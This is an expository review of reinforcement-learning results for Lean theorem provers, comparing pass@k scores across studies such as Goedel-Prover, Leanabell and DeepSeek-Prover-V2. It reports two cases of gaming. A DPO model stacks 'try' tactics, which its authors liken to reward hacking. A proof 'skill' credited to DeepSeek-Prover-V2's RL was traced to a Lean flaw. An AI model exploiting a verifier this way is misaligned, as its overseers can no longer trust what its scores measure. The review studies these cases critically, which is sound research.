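A more recent GRPO run shows a crossover at a much smaller budget. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained their own prover, with 8 billion parameters, for one pass through the training theorems and tested it on all 488 miniF2F problems. Their aim was to speed up training. Lean took about 420 seconds to check each batch of 1,024 proofs, so they trained other models to predict its verdicts. In the *hybrid* run, these predictions replaced any verdicts that Lean hadn't returned after about 90 seconds. The scores are averages over repeated tests, in percent:

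| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 53.8 | 72.8 |
| GRPO, Lean's verdicts, 60-second limit per proof | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, Lean's verdicts, 13-second limit per proof | 59.8 | 69.7 |
| GRPO, hybrid verdicts | 62.2 | 72.4 |

With the 60-second limit, GRPO raised pass@1 by 8.6 points and lowered pass@32 by 1.5 points, or about seven theorems. Milikic and colleagues interpret this as the same sharpening that He and colleagues found. The drop is larger than the variation between repeated tests, but it comes from a single training run.

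The effect of the time limit suggests a cause unrelated to rank bias. A proof that Lean doesn't finish checking in time counts as a failure, so GRPO trains the model away from it even if it is correct. Given ten minutes for each of 870 proofs that had timed out, Lean finished checking 797 and accepted 58% of those. Shortening the limit from 60 to 13 seconds lowered pass@32 by another 1.6 points. The final tests allowed 180 seconds per proof, so they could still count slow proofs that training had discouraged.

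The hybrid run's prediction models accepted 80% of the valid proofs among the timeouts, which may be why its pass@32 hardly fell. A second hybrid run, with a different random seed, scored 72.1%. But by the end of training, the prediction models also accepted and rewarded 29% of the proofs that Lean would have rejected, and this noise could have affected the model in other ways. A GRPO run that used only Lean's verdicts, with a much longer time limit, would show how much of the loss comes from slow proofs.

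## Reinforcement learning added to stronger supervised and reasoning provers

Most of the Lean experiments so far began with the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which proves about half of miniF2F's test theorems. RL might add less to a stronger prover because it has fewer theorems left to prove, or more because it succeeds on more of its training theorems and so gets more signal from them. Several teams have since applied RL to stronger provers, though few tested the resulting provers with more than 128 attempts per theorem.

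### Goedel-Prover, before and after RL

Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 share a base model. Lin and colleagues trained theirs by expert iteration alone, and its scores on miniF2F's test half were well above those of both DeepSeek versions:

| Attempts per theorem | V1.5, supervised | V1.5, RL | Goedel-Prover, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| 3,200 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
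| 25,600 | 55.8 | 58.4 | 64.7 |

Different supervised training of the same base model raised the score by about nine points at every budget, while DeepSeek's RL stage raised it by less than three. The comparison doesn't fully separate supervised training from RL, because Goedel-Prover's first training proofs came from the RL version of V1.5.

Lin and colleagues then trained the supervised model further, once with GRPO and once with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which takes an accepted and a rejected proof of the same theorem and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. They sampled these pairs from the supervised model before training began, so DPO, unlike GRPO, didn't learn from fresh attempts. In a third run, they made DPO favour short proofs by using the shortest accepted proof of each theorem.

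| Further training | 32 attempts (%) | 3,200 attempts (%) | Proof length (supervised = 1) | Uses of `try` per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 62.7 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| GRPO | 60.5 | 63.1 | 1.19 | 5.2 |
| DPO | 60.3 | 64.6 | 1.63 | 10.9 |
| DPO, favouring short proofs | 59.8 | 63.1 | 1.03 | 1.1 |

For Goedel-Prover, GRPO's lead over the supervised model fell from 3.0 points at 32 attempts to 0.4 points, or one theorem, at 3,200. By the same interpolation as for V1.5, the supervised model needs about 14 times as many attempts to match GRPO's score at 32, but only about 1.5 times as many to match its score at 3,200. A difference of one theorem in either direction would put the second ratio between 1 and 2.3. For V1.5, the ratio stayed near 4 over the same range. The drop in Goedel-Prover's ratio is what one would expect if GRPO mostly helped with theorems that the supervised model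 could already prove in a few hundred attempts.

During the GRPO run, the average reward kept rising, but pass@16 stopped improving after about 20 steps. Lin and colleagues suggest that this plateau may come from a mismatch between GRPO's objective and pass@16. They conclude that RL may reduce the variety of a model's proofs and so make extra attempts less useful.

The KL penalty made little difference in their runs, but they only tried weights up to 0.03. He and colleagues had prevented a drop in pass@k at large sampling budgets with a weight of 0.10.

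The choice of training theorems mattered more. GRPO scored highest, at 60.4%, when trained on theorems that the supervised model had proved in up to half of its attempts. When trained on only the harder ones, which the supervised model had proved in at most a quarter of its attempts, it scored 58.2%. The harder set was also only about half as large, so difficulty may not fully explain the lower score. These scores appear to be for 32 attempts, where theorems with very rare successes have little effect on the score. Lin and colleagues also seem to have used test scores to make such choices, which may slightly inflate GRPO's lead at 32 attempts.

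### Several guesses in one proof

The last column of the table shows how training changed the models' proofs. In Lean, `try` runs a tactic and carries on whether or not it works. The DPO model used it about seven times as often as the supervised model did. In one proof, it ran `norm_num`, `decide`, `linarith`, `ring_nf` and `omega` one after another, each inside a `try`, in case one of them finished the proof. Lin and colleagues call such patterns shortcuts and compare them to reward hacking.

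A proof like this combines several attempts into one. Suppose exactly one of five tactics proves a goal, and trying the others doesn't break the proof. A model that picks one of the five at random succeeds in 20% of its attempts, while a model that lists all five always succeeds. Within 32 attempts, both will almost certainly prove the theorem, so listing the tactics only reduces the number of attempts needed.

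The saving is much larger if the theorem has four such goals. Random picks then succeed about once in 625 attempts, so the chance of a proof is 5% within 32 attempts and 99% within 3,200. A habit of listing tactics can therefore look like a new ability in a test with 32 attempts, or even several hundred.

This may partly explain why DPO kept a 1.9-point lead at 3,200 attempts. When Lin and colleagues made it favour short proofs, the extra uses of `try` disappeared and the lead fell to 0.4 points. But GRPO also used `try` more often than the supervised model, and its lead was at most 0.4 points. The explanation remains a guess because the results are single scores that differ by only a few theorems.

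Long lists of tactics also take Lean longer to check. Lin and colleagues tried three ways of scoring proofs that timed out during GRPO. Counting them as ordinary failures gave a test score of 60.2%, a neutral reward gave 58.7%, and a double penalty gave 59.2%. Milikic and colleagues had found that penalizing slow proofs seemed to stop their model from proving some theorems, but no such loss appeared in the Goedel-Prover runs. The model trained with the neutral reward also timed out in 4.5% of attempts in the final test, compared with 1.7%.

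### Leanabell-Prover and the effect of extra examples

*Leanabell-Prover*, by a team at Kuaishou Technology, starts from the supervised versions of V1.5 and Goedel-Prover. The team first trained each model on more verified proofs and on examples, many written by Anthropic's Claude, of a model checking its work and correcting mistakes. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty on theorems that the model had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts.

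With 32 attempts, the best model scored 2.2 points more on miniF2F than the original Goedel-Prover. Because the team also tested the models between the two stages, it is possible to separate the effect of the examples from that of RL:

| Model | 32 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1.5, supervised | 48.2 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| V1.5 after extra examples | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
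| V1.5 after extra examples and GRPO | 56.6 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Goedel-Prover, supervised | 57.6 | – | – |
| Goedel-Prover after extra examples | 58.2 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Goedel-Prover after extra examples and GRPO | 59.8 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

For V1.5, the extra examples added 6.7 points at 32 attempts and RL added 1.7. For Goedel-Prover, which had already trained on far more proofs, the examples added only 0.6 points, but RL still added 1.6. DeepSeek's own RL stage added 1.8 points to a model that started at 48.2%. Over this range of starting scores, better supervised training reduced the benefit of more supervised training but hardly changed the benefit of RL.

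RL's gain persisted as the number of attempts rose. It grew from 1.7 to 2.3 points for V1.5 and stayed at 1.6 or 1.7 points, or four theorems at each budget, for Goedel-Prover. Four gains with no losses would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the Goedel-Prover result is weak evidence on its own.

The test also stops at 128 attempts, where the RL model scored 61.1%. The original Goedel-Prover reached 62.7% with 3,200 attempts. By the same interpolation as before, it would need about 750 attempts to score 61.1%, or six times as many as the RL model. This ratio includes the effect of the extra examples. It also doesn't show whether the RL model would keep its lead at 3,200 attempts, where Lin and colleagues' own GRPO model had lost most of its lead.

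Before starting RL, the Leanabell team measured both supervised models' pass@16 at several sampling temperatures, to check that small groups of attempts would often include a success. The team judged that both models explored well enough. Because the test covered only the supervised models, it can't show whether RL later narrowed the range of proofs. On that question, the team cites the continued improvement between 32 and 128 attempts, which is better evidence but covers only a fourfold increase. The team also noticed that the model's habit of checking and correcting its own work, learned from the examples, weakened during RL.

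### Rewards for single proof steps

Plain GRPO treats every part of a failed proof alike, even if only the last line is wrong. Lean's error messages give the position of each faulty tactic, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes a way to use this information in training.

The method keeps GRPO's advantage for the proof as a whole and adds a second term at the first token of each tactic. This token usually names the tactic, so it largely decides what kind of step comes next. The second term is

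$$\varphi - \mu,$$

where μ is the share of the group's attempts that Lean accepted. The score φ is 1 for every tactic in an accepted proof. In a rejected proof, it is −0.05 for tactics before the first error and −0.1 for the faulty tactic and everything after it.

Suppose Lean accepts one attempt in a group of four. In the accepted proof, the first token of each tactic has a total advantage of about 2.5. In a rejected proof, it is −0.88 before the first error and −0.93 from the error onwards. Training therefore penalizes sound steps in a failed proof almost as much as faulty ones. The larger change from plain GRPO is the extra weight on the choice of tactic.

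When all attempts in a group fail, plain GRPO provides no learning signal, but this formula still gives −0.05 to the sound steps and −0.1 to the rest. The model can therefore learn from theorems it never proves, though only what to avoid.

The researchers, at the Korean institute KAIST, tested this on two provers. One was STP-Lean, a supervised prover of about Goedel-Prover's strength. The other was the supervised V1.5 with additional training on STP-Lean's data. They ran GRPO on 10,000 theorems, with and without the step rewards. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points:

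| Starting model and training | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, plain GRPO | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| STP-Lean, with step rewards | +1.2 | +2.5 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| V1.5 with STP data, plain GRPO | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| V1.5 with STP data, with step rewards | +1.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The step rewards did at least as well as plain GRPO in every column, but the pattern across budgets is inconsistent. On miniF2F, their gain doubled between 32 and 64 attempts for STP-Lean but fell by more than half for V1.5. Most of the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1 point, so these shifts are probably noise, and 64 attempts is too few to show how either curve would continue.

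It is also unclear how much distinguishing sound from faulty steps contributes. When the researchers gave all tactics in a failed proof the same penalty, STP-Lean scored 57.7% on miniF2F with 32 attempts and 58.7% with 64. With the full method, it scored 57.1% and 59.2%. On ProofNet, the full method scored about a percentage point higher with both 32 and 64 attempts.

Step rewards also made the model's token choices more predictable than plain GRPO did. The researchers argue that the model hasn't collapsed onto a few proofs, because average proof length stayed stable. This is weak evidence, since a model can repeat the same proof without any change in length. A count of distinct proofs per theorem, or a test with thousands of attempts, would be more informative.

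### Provers that reason before writing Lean

The provers above write Lean code immediately or with short comments. Newer ones first reason at length in ordinary language, often trying out fragments of Lean along the way. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied RL to two such models with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and a distilled version of Kimina-Prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had already been trained on a larger model's outputs and then with RL.

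Their method lets the model use Lean while it works. The model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and if the proof fails, the model reads the error message and writes a revised version. Ji and colleagues taught this format with about 7,000 examples and then trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. As a control, they also ran the same RL algorithm without any error messages. The scores are percentages on miniF2F with 32 attempts:

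| Starting model | Before training | Plain RL | New method, first proof only | New method, one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B | 63.1 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 76.6 |

The headline gains are 5.3 points for the Kimina model and 1.0 for the DeepSeek model, but most of this comes from the revision. If only the first proof counts, the Kimina model gains 1.6 points and the DeepSeek model loses 0.2. Each failed proof also gets a second try guided by an error message, which the starting models did not have. Using Lean's messages well is a useful skill, but the headline gains don't measure the effect of RL on independent attempts. Plain RL is the fairer comparison, and it added 2.4 points to the weaker model and nothing to the stronger one.

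With 128 attempts and one revision, the Kimina model's lead fell to 3.2 points and the DeepSeek model's rose to 2.0. The rise may only reflect a baseline score that was low by chance at 128 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 75.6% with 32 attempts, 76.2% with 128 and 79.9% with 1,024, a gain of 0.6 points and then 3.7. A straight line between the first and last scores, with attempts on a logarithmic scale, would put the baseline at about 77.3% with 128 attempts. The lead would then be 0.9 points, much the same as with 32 attempts.

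On other benchmarks, the Kimina model improved substantially, while the DeepSeek model improved little or not at all. On ProofNet, the Kimina model gained 3.1 points with 32 attempts and 6.4 with 128, while the DeepSeek model gained 0.7 points with 32 attempts and lost 0.2 with 128. On ProverBench, a set of 325 competition and textbook problems, the DeepSeek model lost 1.2 points with 32 attempts and 2.1 with 128, even though it could revise its proofs.

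Ji and colleagues give two reasons why the stronger model gained less. The first is that fewer theorems are of suitable difficulty for training a strong model with RL. From the same source of problems, their filter kept 3,800 theorems for the Kimina model and 1,700 for the DeepSeek model. They also suspect that the DeepSeek model had already made most of the available gains in its earlier RL. If so, the result shows that a second round of RL has diminishing returns, not that RL does little for a strong supervised prover.

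### Goedel-Prover-V2 and model averaging

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the familiar trade-off in a much stronger prover. Late in training, pass@1 rose while pass@32 fell. This happened in supervised training as well as in RL, so RL isn't the only cause.

The unlikeliness reward tries to prevent such a loss during training. Model averaging repairs it afterwards. If θ₀ stands for the base model's parameters and θ for those of the trained model, the averaged model uses

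$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta,$$

with α between 0 and 1. For example, if training moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.60, then α = 0.8 sets it to 0.58. The result keeps most of what training changed and undoes the rest. Lin and colleagues averaged the model after supervised training, started RL from the averaged version, and averaged again at the end.

They tested values of α from 0.6 to 0.9 on checkpoints from steps 60, 80 and 90 of RL. More weight on the base model always lowered pass@1, but pass@32 was highest at an intermediate value. A model with some weight on the base model therefore proved more theorems in 32 attempts than one with very little, although each attempt was less likely to succeed.

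In half of Lin and colleagues' RL examples, the model had to write a complete proof, and in the other half it had to correct a failed one. As RL went on, pass@32 for complete proofs levelled off, but pass@32 with corrections kept rising. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortage of good correction examples in the supervised stage, which would mean that RL helped more with correction because supervised training had covered it poorly. The Leanabell results on V1.5 and Goedel-Prover fit this explanation less well, because RL's gain there hardly depended on the amount of prior supervised training.

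The finished 32-billion-parameter model proved 88.1% of miniF2F's test theorems with 32 attempts and 92.2% with 8,192, on a version of the benchmark with some faulty statements corrected. Its score did not rise between 4,096 and 8,192 attempts. When the model could use Lean's error messages to revise each proof up to five times, and had more room for its reasoning, it averaged 92.7% with 32 attempts, slightly above its score with 8,192 independent attempts.

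An RL-trained prover doesn't always level off like this. In the scores Lin and colleagues list, Kimina-Prover Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model with an RL stage, rose from 68.9% with 32 attempts to 80.7% with 8,192. But both curves describe finished models. Without the same curve for the model before RL, we can't tell whether RL preserved the variety of proofs or the starting model's curve was even steeper. Goedel-Prover-V2's comparison of training stages stops at 32 attempts, and the final model's results reflect both RL and averaging.

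### The pairs side by side

The table lists the before-and-after comparisons on miniF2F, ordered by the starting model's score, and includes two earlier results for reference. Gains are in percentage points. The last column shows which comparisons are matched pairs.

| Starting model | Score at 32 attempts | What changed | Gain at 32 | Gain at the largest budget | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
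| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, supervised | 48.2 | GRPO | +1.8 | +2.8 at 102,400 | yes |
| V1.5 with Leanabell's examples | 54.9 | GRPO | +1.7 | +2.3 at 128 | yes |
| V1.5 with STP data | 54.9 | GRPO | +0.4 | +0.2 at 64 | yes |
| V1.5 with STP data | 54.9 | GRPO and step rewards | +1.4 | +0.6 at 64 | yes |
| STP-Lean | 55.9 | GRPO | −0.2 | +1.2 at 64 | yes |
| STP-Lean | 55.9 | GRPO and step rewards | +1.2 | +2.5 at 64 | yes |
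| Goedel-Prover, supervised | 57.5 | GRPO | +3.0 | +0.4 at 3,200 | yes |
| Goedel-Prover, supervised | 57.5 | DPO | +2.8 | +1.9 at 3,200 | yes |
| Goedel-Prover with Leanabell's examples | 58.2 | GRPO | +1.6 | +1.7 at 128 | yes |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B | 63.1 | Plain RL | +2.4 | – | yes |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B | 63.1 | Examples, RL and revision | +5.3 | +3.2 at 128 | no |
| Milikic and colleagues' prover (all 488 problems) | 72.8 | GRPO | −1.5 | – | yes |
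| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6 | Plain RL | 0.0 | – | yes |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6 | Examples, RL and revision | +1.0 | +2.0 at 128 | no |

Only the V1.5 and Goedel-Prover pairs were tested beyond 128 attempts. In the other rows, the supervised model could still overtake the RL model at larger budgets, as it did in He and colleagues' experiment, but only at the largest budgets they tested, up to 512 attempts. V1.5's lead after RL lasted, while Goedel-Prover's lead after GRPO nearly vanished. Goedel-Prover started from the stronger model, but the two RL runs also differed in their theorems, group sizes and KL penalties, so the starting model may not explain the difference.

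At 32 attempts, plain RL added up to 3 points to the provers that started below 65% and nothing to the two that started above 70%. Part of this pattern arises because provers gain different amounts from extra attempts. Quadrupling a low success rate per attempt is equivalent to quadrupling the number of attempts, and going from 32 attempts to 128 raises the distilled Kimina model's score by 4.1 points but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's by only 0.6. RL could therefore quadruple the DeepSeek model's success rate on hard theorems and barely change its score, which has a standard deviation of half a point.

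ProofNet is a better test of the same model, because the extra attempts raise its score there by 2.4 points. With 32 attempts and a revision of each failed proof, Ji and colleagues' version scored 0.7 points higher than its starting model, about the gain expected from 1.5 times as many attempts. With 128 attempts, it scored slightly lower than the starting model. The small gain on miniF2F is therefore probably not just due to that benchmark being too easy.

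## A study in which further attempts found no new proofs

A pass@k test usually gives a prover the same prompt for every attempt, so any variety in its proofs comes from random sampling. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Zachary Burton tested the effect of having the experimenter supply some of the variety. The study appeared in January 2026, and Burton revised it for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

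With ordinary sampling, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proved 38 of miniF2F's 244 test theorems in 16 attempts per theorem and 42 in 32. Another 32 attempts proved no new theorems. When Burton made the proofs open with different tactics, the same model proved 55, 58 and 60 theorems in 16, 32 and 64 attempts. Burton calls the plateau under ordinary sampling *mode collapse*, meaning that the model keeps writing much the same proof, and attributes it to RL. However, the scores with ordinary sampling are about a third of what DeepSeek reported for this model.

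### The schedule of openings

The schedule has 15 openings. One is empty, so the model writes the whole proof. Each of the others supplies the first tactic or two, and the model continues from there. Some openings only prepare the goal, such as `constructor`, which splits a goal with two parts into two goals. Others, such as `linarith`, can finish a proof outright. After 15 attempts the openings repeat, now with a verbal hint in a comment before the theorem. The seven hints include advice to simplify first or to consider induction.

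To see why this might help, let q be the probability that the model opens with tactic t, and s its chance of completing the proof after that opening. Its success rate per attempt is then

$$p = \sum_t q_t\, s_t.$$

Suppose a model starts its proof of a theorem with `simp` in only one attempt in a thousand. It completes the proof half the time after that opening and fails after any other. Then p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.0005, and 64 ordinary attempts have about a 3% chance of producing a proof, compared with 50% for a single attempt that starts with `simp`.

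A model with a flat curve may therefore be able to complete more proofs than the curve shows. Similarly, a model that loses coverage after RL may still be able to finish a proof but have stopped choosing a useful opening. Choosing the opening is part of proving a theorem, though, and in this experiment Burton did some of the choosing.

### Controls and repeated runs

A varied prompt might help whatever it contains. To check, Burton ran three control conditions with 16 attempts per theorem:

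| Prompts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Schedule of openings | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 38 | – | – |
| Irrelevant comments | 25 | – | – |
| Hints about tactics, in words | 48 | – | – |

Paraphrases such as "Complete this Lean 4 proof" didn't change the total, and the model proved 13 fewer theorems with meaningless comments such as "approach alpha". Varied wording alone therefore doesn't explain the gain.

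Luck is also an unlikely explanation. At 16 attempts, the schedule gained 20 theorems and lost three. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,000 times. Two more runs with different random seeds gave net gains of 9 and 11, so the average net gain over three runs is 12.3, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The headline improvement of 45% comes from the first run alone, and the average over all three is about 34%.

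It is less clear that variety produced the gain. The hints in words proved 48 theorems, against 49 for the average run of the full schedule. Burton traces eight of the 20 new theorems to attempts with a hint and no forced tactic. The schedule's first 16 attempts include only one of these, with a comment suggesting that the proof start by simplifying with `simp`, so that one attempt proved eight theorems that 16 attempts without the comment had missed. The ordinary prompt may have been a poor one. Giving the same hint in all 16 attempts would help separate the effect of a better prompt from the effect of variety.

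The forced tactics account for the other 12 theorems, and the model may have contributed little to some of these proofs. Burton acknowledges that `aesop`, an automated proof search, and `norm_num`, which simplifies numerical expressions, are close to complete proof procedures. The same is true of `linarith`, `nlinarith` and `ring` on suitable goals. Running the openings in Lean without any model would show how many theorems they prove.

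### Easy theorems and stronger provers

Most of the recovered theorems were easy. Burton graded each theorem by how many of the other test runs had proved it, and the two easiest grades accounted for 15 of the schedule's net gain of 17 theorems. Many of the new theorems were school exercises in algebra and number theory. The schedule mainly helped V1.5-RL prove theorems that other provers had already proved without help.

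That may explain why the supervised Goedel-Prover didn't benefit. The table gives theorems proved with 16 attempts:

| Model | Prompts | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1.5-RL | Same every time | 38 | 35 | 37 | 36.7 |
| V1.5-RL | Schedule of openings | 55 | 44 | 48 | 49.0 |
| Goedel-Prover, supervised | Same every time | 90 | 102 | 101 | 97.7 |
| Goedel-Prover, supervised | Schedule of openings | 85 | 90 | 88 | 87.7 |

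Burton suggests that supervised training leaves a model with a broad range of openings, while RL trains it away from all but a few. If so, the schedule restores openings that V1.5-RL has stopped using and only hinders Goedel-Prover. But Goedel-Prover already proved nearly three times as many theorems, so it had fewer easy ones left to recover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is both stronger and RL-trained, and the schedule raised its total by just one theorem. This suggests that the strength of the prover matters more than whether it had RL.

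Burton puts more weight on three theorems that V2-7B proved with the schedule but that no ordinary run in the study had proved. Two are olympiad problems, from 1960 and 1962. The third states that x⁵ = y² + 4 has no solution in integers. However, in 2024 Xin and colleagues had published proofs of the 1960 problem and the equation by an earlier model, V1.5. The proof for the equation compares remainders on division by 11: x⁵ leaves 0, 1 or 10, while y² + 4 leaves 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. It opens with `have`, which introduces an intermediate claim and isn't one of the schedule's openings.

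The same two proofs show that the choice between ordinary prompts can also matter on single theorems. Xin and colleagues chose them as cases where the model succeeded with one of DeepSeek's two standard prompts and failed with the other. It found the olympiad proof with the prompt that asks only for code, and the other proof with the prompt that asks for comments.

Varied tactics can also help a prover trained without RL. *3D-Prover* (2024) works with ReProver, a supervised model that suggests one tactic at a time for a tree search. It selects tactics that are both likely and different from one another. On miniF2F, this did better than either keeping the most likely tactics or picking at random, and the selection method mattered more when the search kept fewer tactics at each step. A benefit from variety therefore does not by itself show that RL has narrowed a model.

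### Why the scores are so low

With 32 attempts, V1.5-RL scored 17.2% in Burton's test. Xin and colleagues had reported 50.0% and He and colleagues 49.2%, or about 120 theorems instead of 42. Goedel-Prover also fell short, with 36.9% at 32 attempts where Lin and colleagues reported 57.6%. Since a supervised model lost ground as well, the cause probably lies in the test setup. Several settings differed from DeepSeek's:

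| Setting | Burton | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1 |
| Longest attempt, in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Time limit for checking a proof | 120 seconds | 300 seconds |

The lower temperature could flatten the curve between 16 and 64 attempts. But V1.5-RL was already far behind at 16, where a low temperature usually does little harm, so temperature is unlikely to explain why the model lost two thirds of its theorems.

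The token limit is an even weaker candidate, because V1.5-RL's attempts average fewer than 500 tokens even with comments.

A limit of 120 seconds is also generous for most proofs, but it could still cause failures on an overloaded machine, because Burton's method of checking restarts Lean and reloads Mathlib for each file. Burton chose a version of Lean that matches V1.5's training, so an outdated version is not the problem.

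The prompt could have a larger effect. DeepSeek trained V1.5 on prompts with a fixed layout: a request to complete some Lean code, the imports, a comment stating the problem in ordinary language, and then the formal statement. Burton's hints go where that comment would be, so they may have helped partly by making the prompt more like the ones used in training. Meaningless comments led to the loss of 13 theorems, which also suggests that the scores in this setup depended heavily on the layout.

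Post-processing errors are another serious possibility. Before Lean can check a proof, a program has to extract it from the model's output and join it to the theorem. When Burton tried to add Kimina-Prover to the study, the program couldn't handle that model's format, and Lean rejected the result. After a repair, 20 of 35 sampled trials succeeded.

A smaller fault of this kind could produce much of the pattern for V1.5-RL. Suppose the program removed the spaces at the start of the model's output. Lean requires the tactics in a block to line up, so proofs of several lines would fail while one-line proofs passed. The curve would flatten early because the model would soon have found most of the one-line proofs it could write. Forced tactics that finish a goal in one line would look unusually effective. There is no evidence that this fault occurred, but reading a few dozen rejected proofs would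 help rule out such errors.

Goedel-Prover's results are another reason to suspect the setup. One run proved 90 theorems with 16 attempts per theorem and still 90 with 32, while two other runs proved 102 and 101 with 16. If the attempts were independent, 32 of them would very rarely prove about a dozen fewer theorems than 16. Some problem may have affected the same theorems throughout a run.

Even without a fault, a flat stretch between 32 and 64 attempts would be unsurprising. In DeepSeek's tests, V1.5-RL's average score rose from 50.0% to 50.7% over that range, a gain of 1.7 theorems. With so small an expected gain, about 18% of runs would produce no new proofs. The score kept rising with more attempts, so the flat stretch did not mark a limit.

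Burton's comparison between prompts is still partly valid despite these doubts. Both conditions used the same model and checker, and the schedule led to valid proofs that ordinary sampling had missed in that setup. The size of the gain probably won't carry over to a better setup. Under DeepSeek's settings, V1.5-RL proves about 122 theorems with 32 ordinary attempts, twice as many as it proved with Burton's schedule and 64 attempts. Because the recovered theorems were mostly easy, DeepSeek's ordinary sampling probably proves many of them already.

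### Whether RL created the ability and then narrowed it

Burton also tested V1.5's base model, which proved no theorems with or without the schedule. Burton concludes from this that RL creates the ability to prove theorems and then narrows it to a few kinds of proof.

The first half of this conclusion conflicts with the results of Xin and colleagues, who reported that the base model proved 29.7% of the theorems, or about 72, with 128 attempts and three example proofs in each prompt. That is more than the RL version proved in any of Burton's tests, so the base model's score of zero in those tests probably comes from the prompt or the checking.

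The comparison also skips the released supervised version, which scored within about two points of the RL version at 32 attempts in DeepSeek's tests.

For the second half, Burton examined the first tactic in each proof that V1.5-RL sampled in the run with 64 attempts per theorem. On 120 of the 244 theorems, every sampled proof opened with the same tactic, and the median theorem had two different openings. Three tactics, `have`, `rw` and `norm_num`, accounted for 65% of all openings.

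This shows little variety in the first word of a proof, but 37% of the openings were `have`, which can introduce any intermediate claim, so two proofs that begin with it may have nothing else in common. The count also covers 13,159 attempts, whereas 64 for every theorem would make 15,616. The run may have stopped working on a theorem once it had a proof, which would explain the shortfall. If so, some theorems had a single opening only because the model proved them within a few attempts.

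More importantly, the count covers only the RL version, sampled at a temperature that itself reduces variety. Without the same count for the supervised version, we can't conclude that RL narrowed the range of openings. Better evidence for narrowing in Lean comes from He and colleagues, who found that the number of different proofs fell during their GRPO runs.

Burton sees a further sign of collapse in how little V1.5-RL's total varied between runs with ordinary sampling. The standard deviation was only 1.5 theorems, compared with 6.7 for Goedel-Prover, but three runs of each model give a very rough estimate. Over 16 runs with 32 attempts each, Xin and colleagues measured standard deviations equivalent to about 1.2 theorems for the RL version of V1.5 and 1.5 for the supervised version. By this measure, the RL version was hardly more repetitive than the model it started from.

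A direct test would be to run the supervised and RL versions of V1.5 with the same schedule, using DeepSeek's prompts and sampling settings. If RL caused the collapse, the schedule should help the RL version much more. No independent team appears to have published this test or a replication of Burton's experiment.

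## PutnamBench and the skill that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was said to discover

RL barely changed DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score on miniF2F, partly because the benchmark left that model little room to improve. PutnamBench is much harder. When it came out in July 2024, the methods its makers tested had solved only 1 of its 640 Lean problems (George Tsoukalas, one of the makers, on the Lean Zulip forum, 2024).

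In April 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a much larger model had solved 49 problems. It also described a proof technique that the smaller 7B model had supposedly discovered through RL. Within two days, Lean users traced the technique to a flaw in the version of Lean that DeepSeek used.

### Counts near zero

These are the numbers of PutnamBench problems the provers solved, as Ren and colleagues first published them. The benchmark had 644 problems when the first two provers were tested and 658 by the time of DeepSeek's tests. "Direct" means the model writes Lean code at once, and "reasoning" means it first works through the problem in text.

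| Prover | 32 attempts | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover, supervised | 6 | – | 7 | – | – |
| STP, supervised | – | 7 | – | – | 8 |
| V2-7B, direct | 11 | 15 | – | 23 | – |
| V2-7B, reasoning | 9 | 10 | – | 11 | – |
| V2-671B, direct | 9 | 11 | – | 16 | – |
| V2-671B, reasoning | 22 | 33 | – | 49 | – |

An effect of RL on the weaker provers would hardly show up on PutnamBench. STP solved only one more problem with 25 times as many attempts. On miniF2F, V1.5's RL stage helped roughly as much as quadrupling the number of attempts. If STP's count on PutnamBench rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, an RL stage with the same effect would add only about 0.4 of a problem.

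The same improvement would be easy to see in the 671-billion-parameter model. With reasoning, it solved 11 more problems in 128 attempts than in 32, and another 16 in 1,024. That is a little over five problems per doubling of attempts in both ranges, with no sign of levelling off.

Comparing the large model before and after RL would therefore have been informative, but Ren and colleagues gave no PutnamBench counts for the supervised version of either model. A forum user asked in May 2025 how much GRPO had added to the earlier training, but nobody gave a figure. Xin and colleagues and Lin and colleagues ran the matched comparisons with thousands of attempts on miniF2F and ProofNet.

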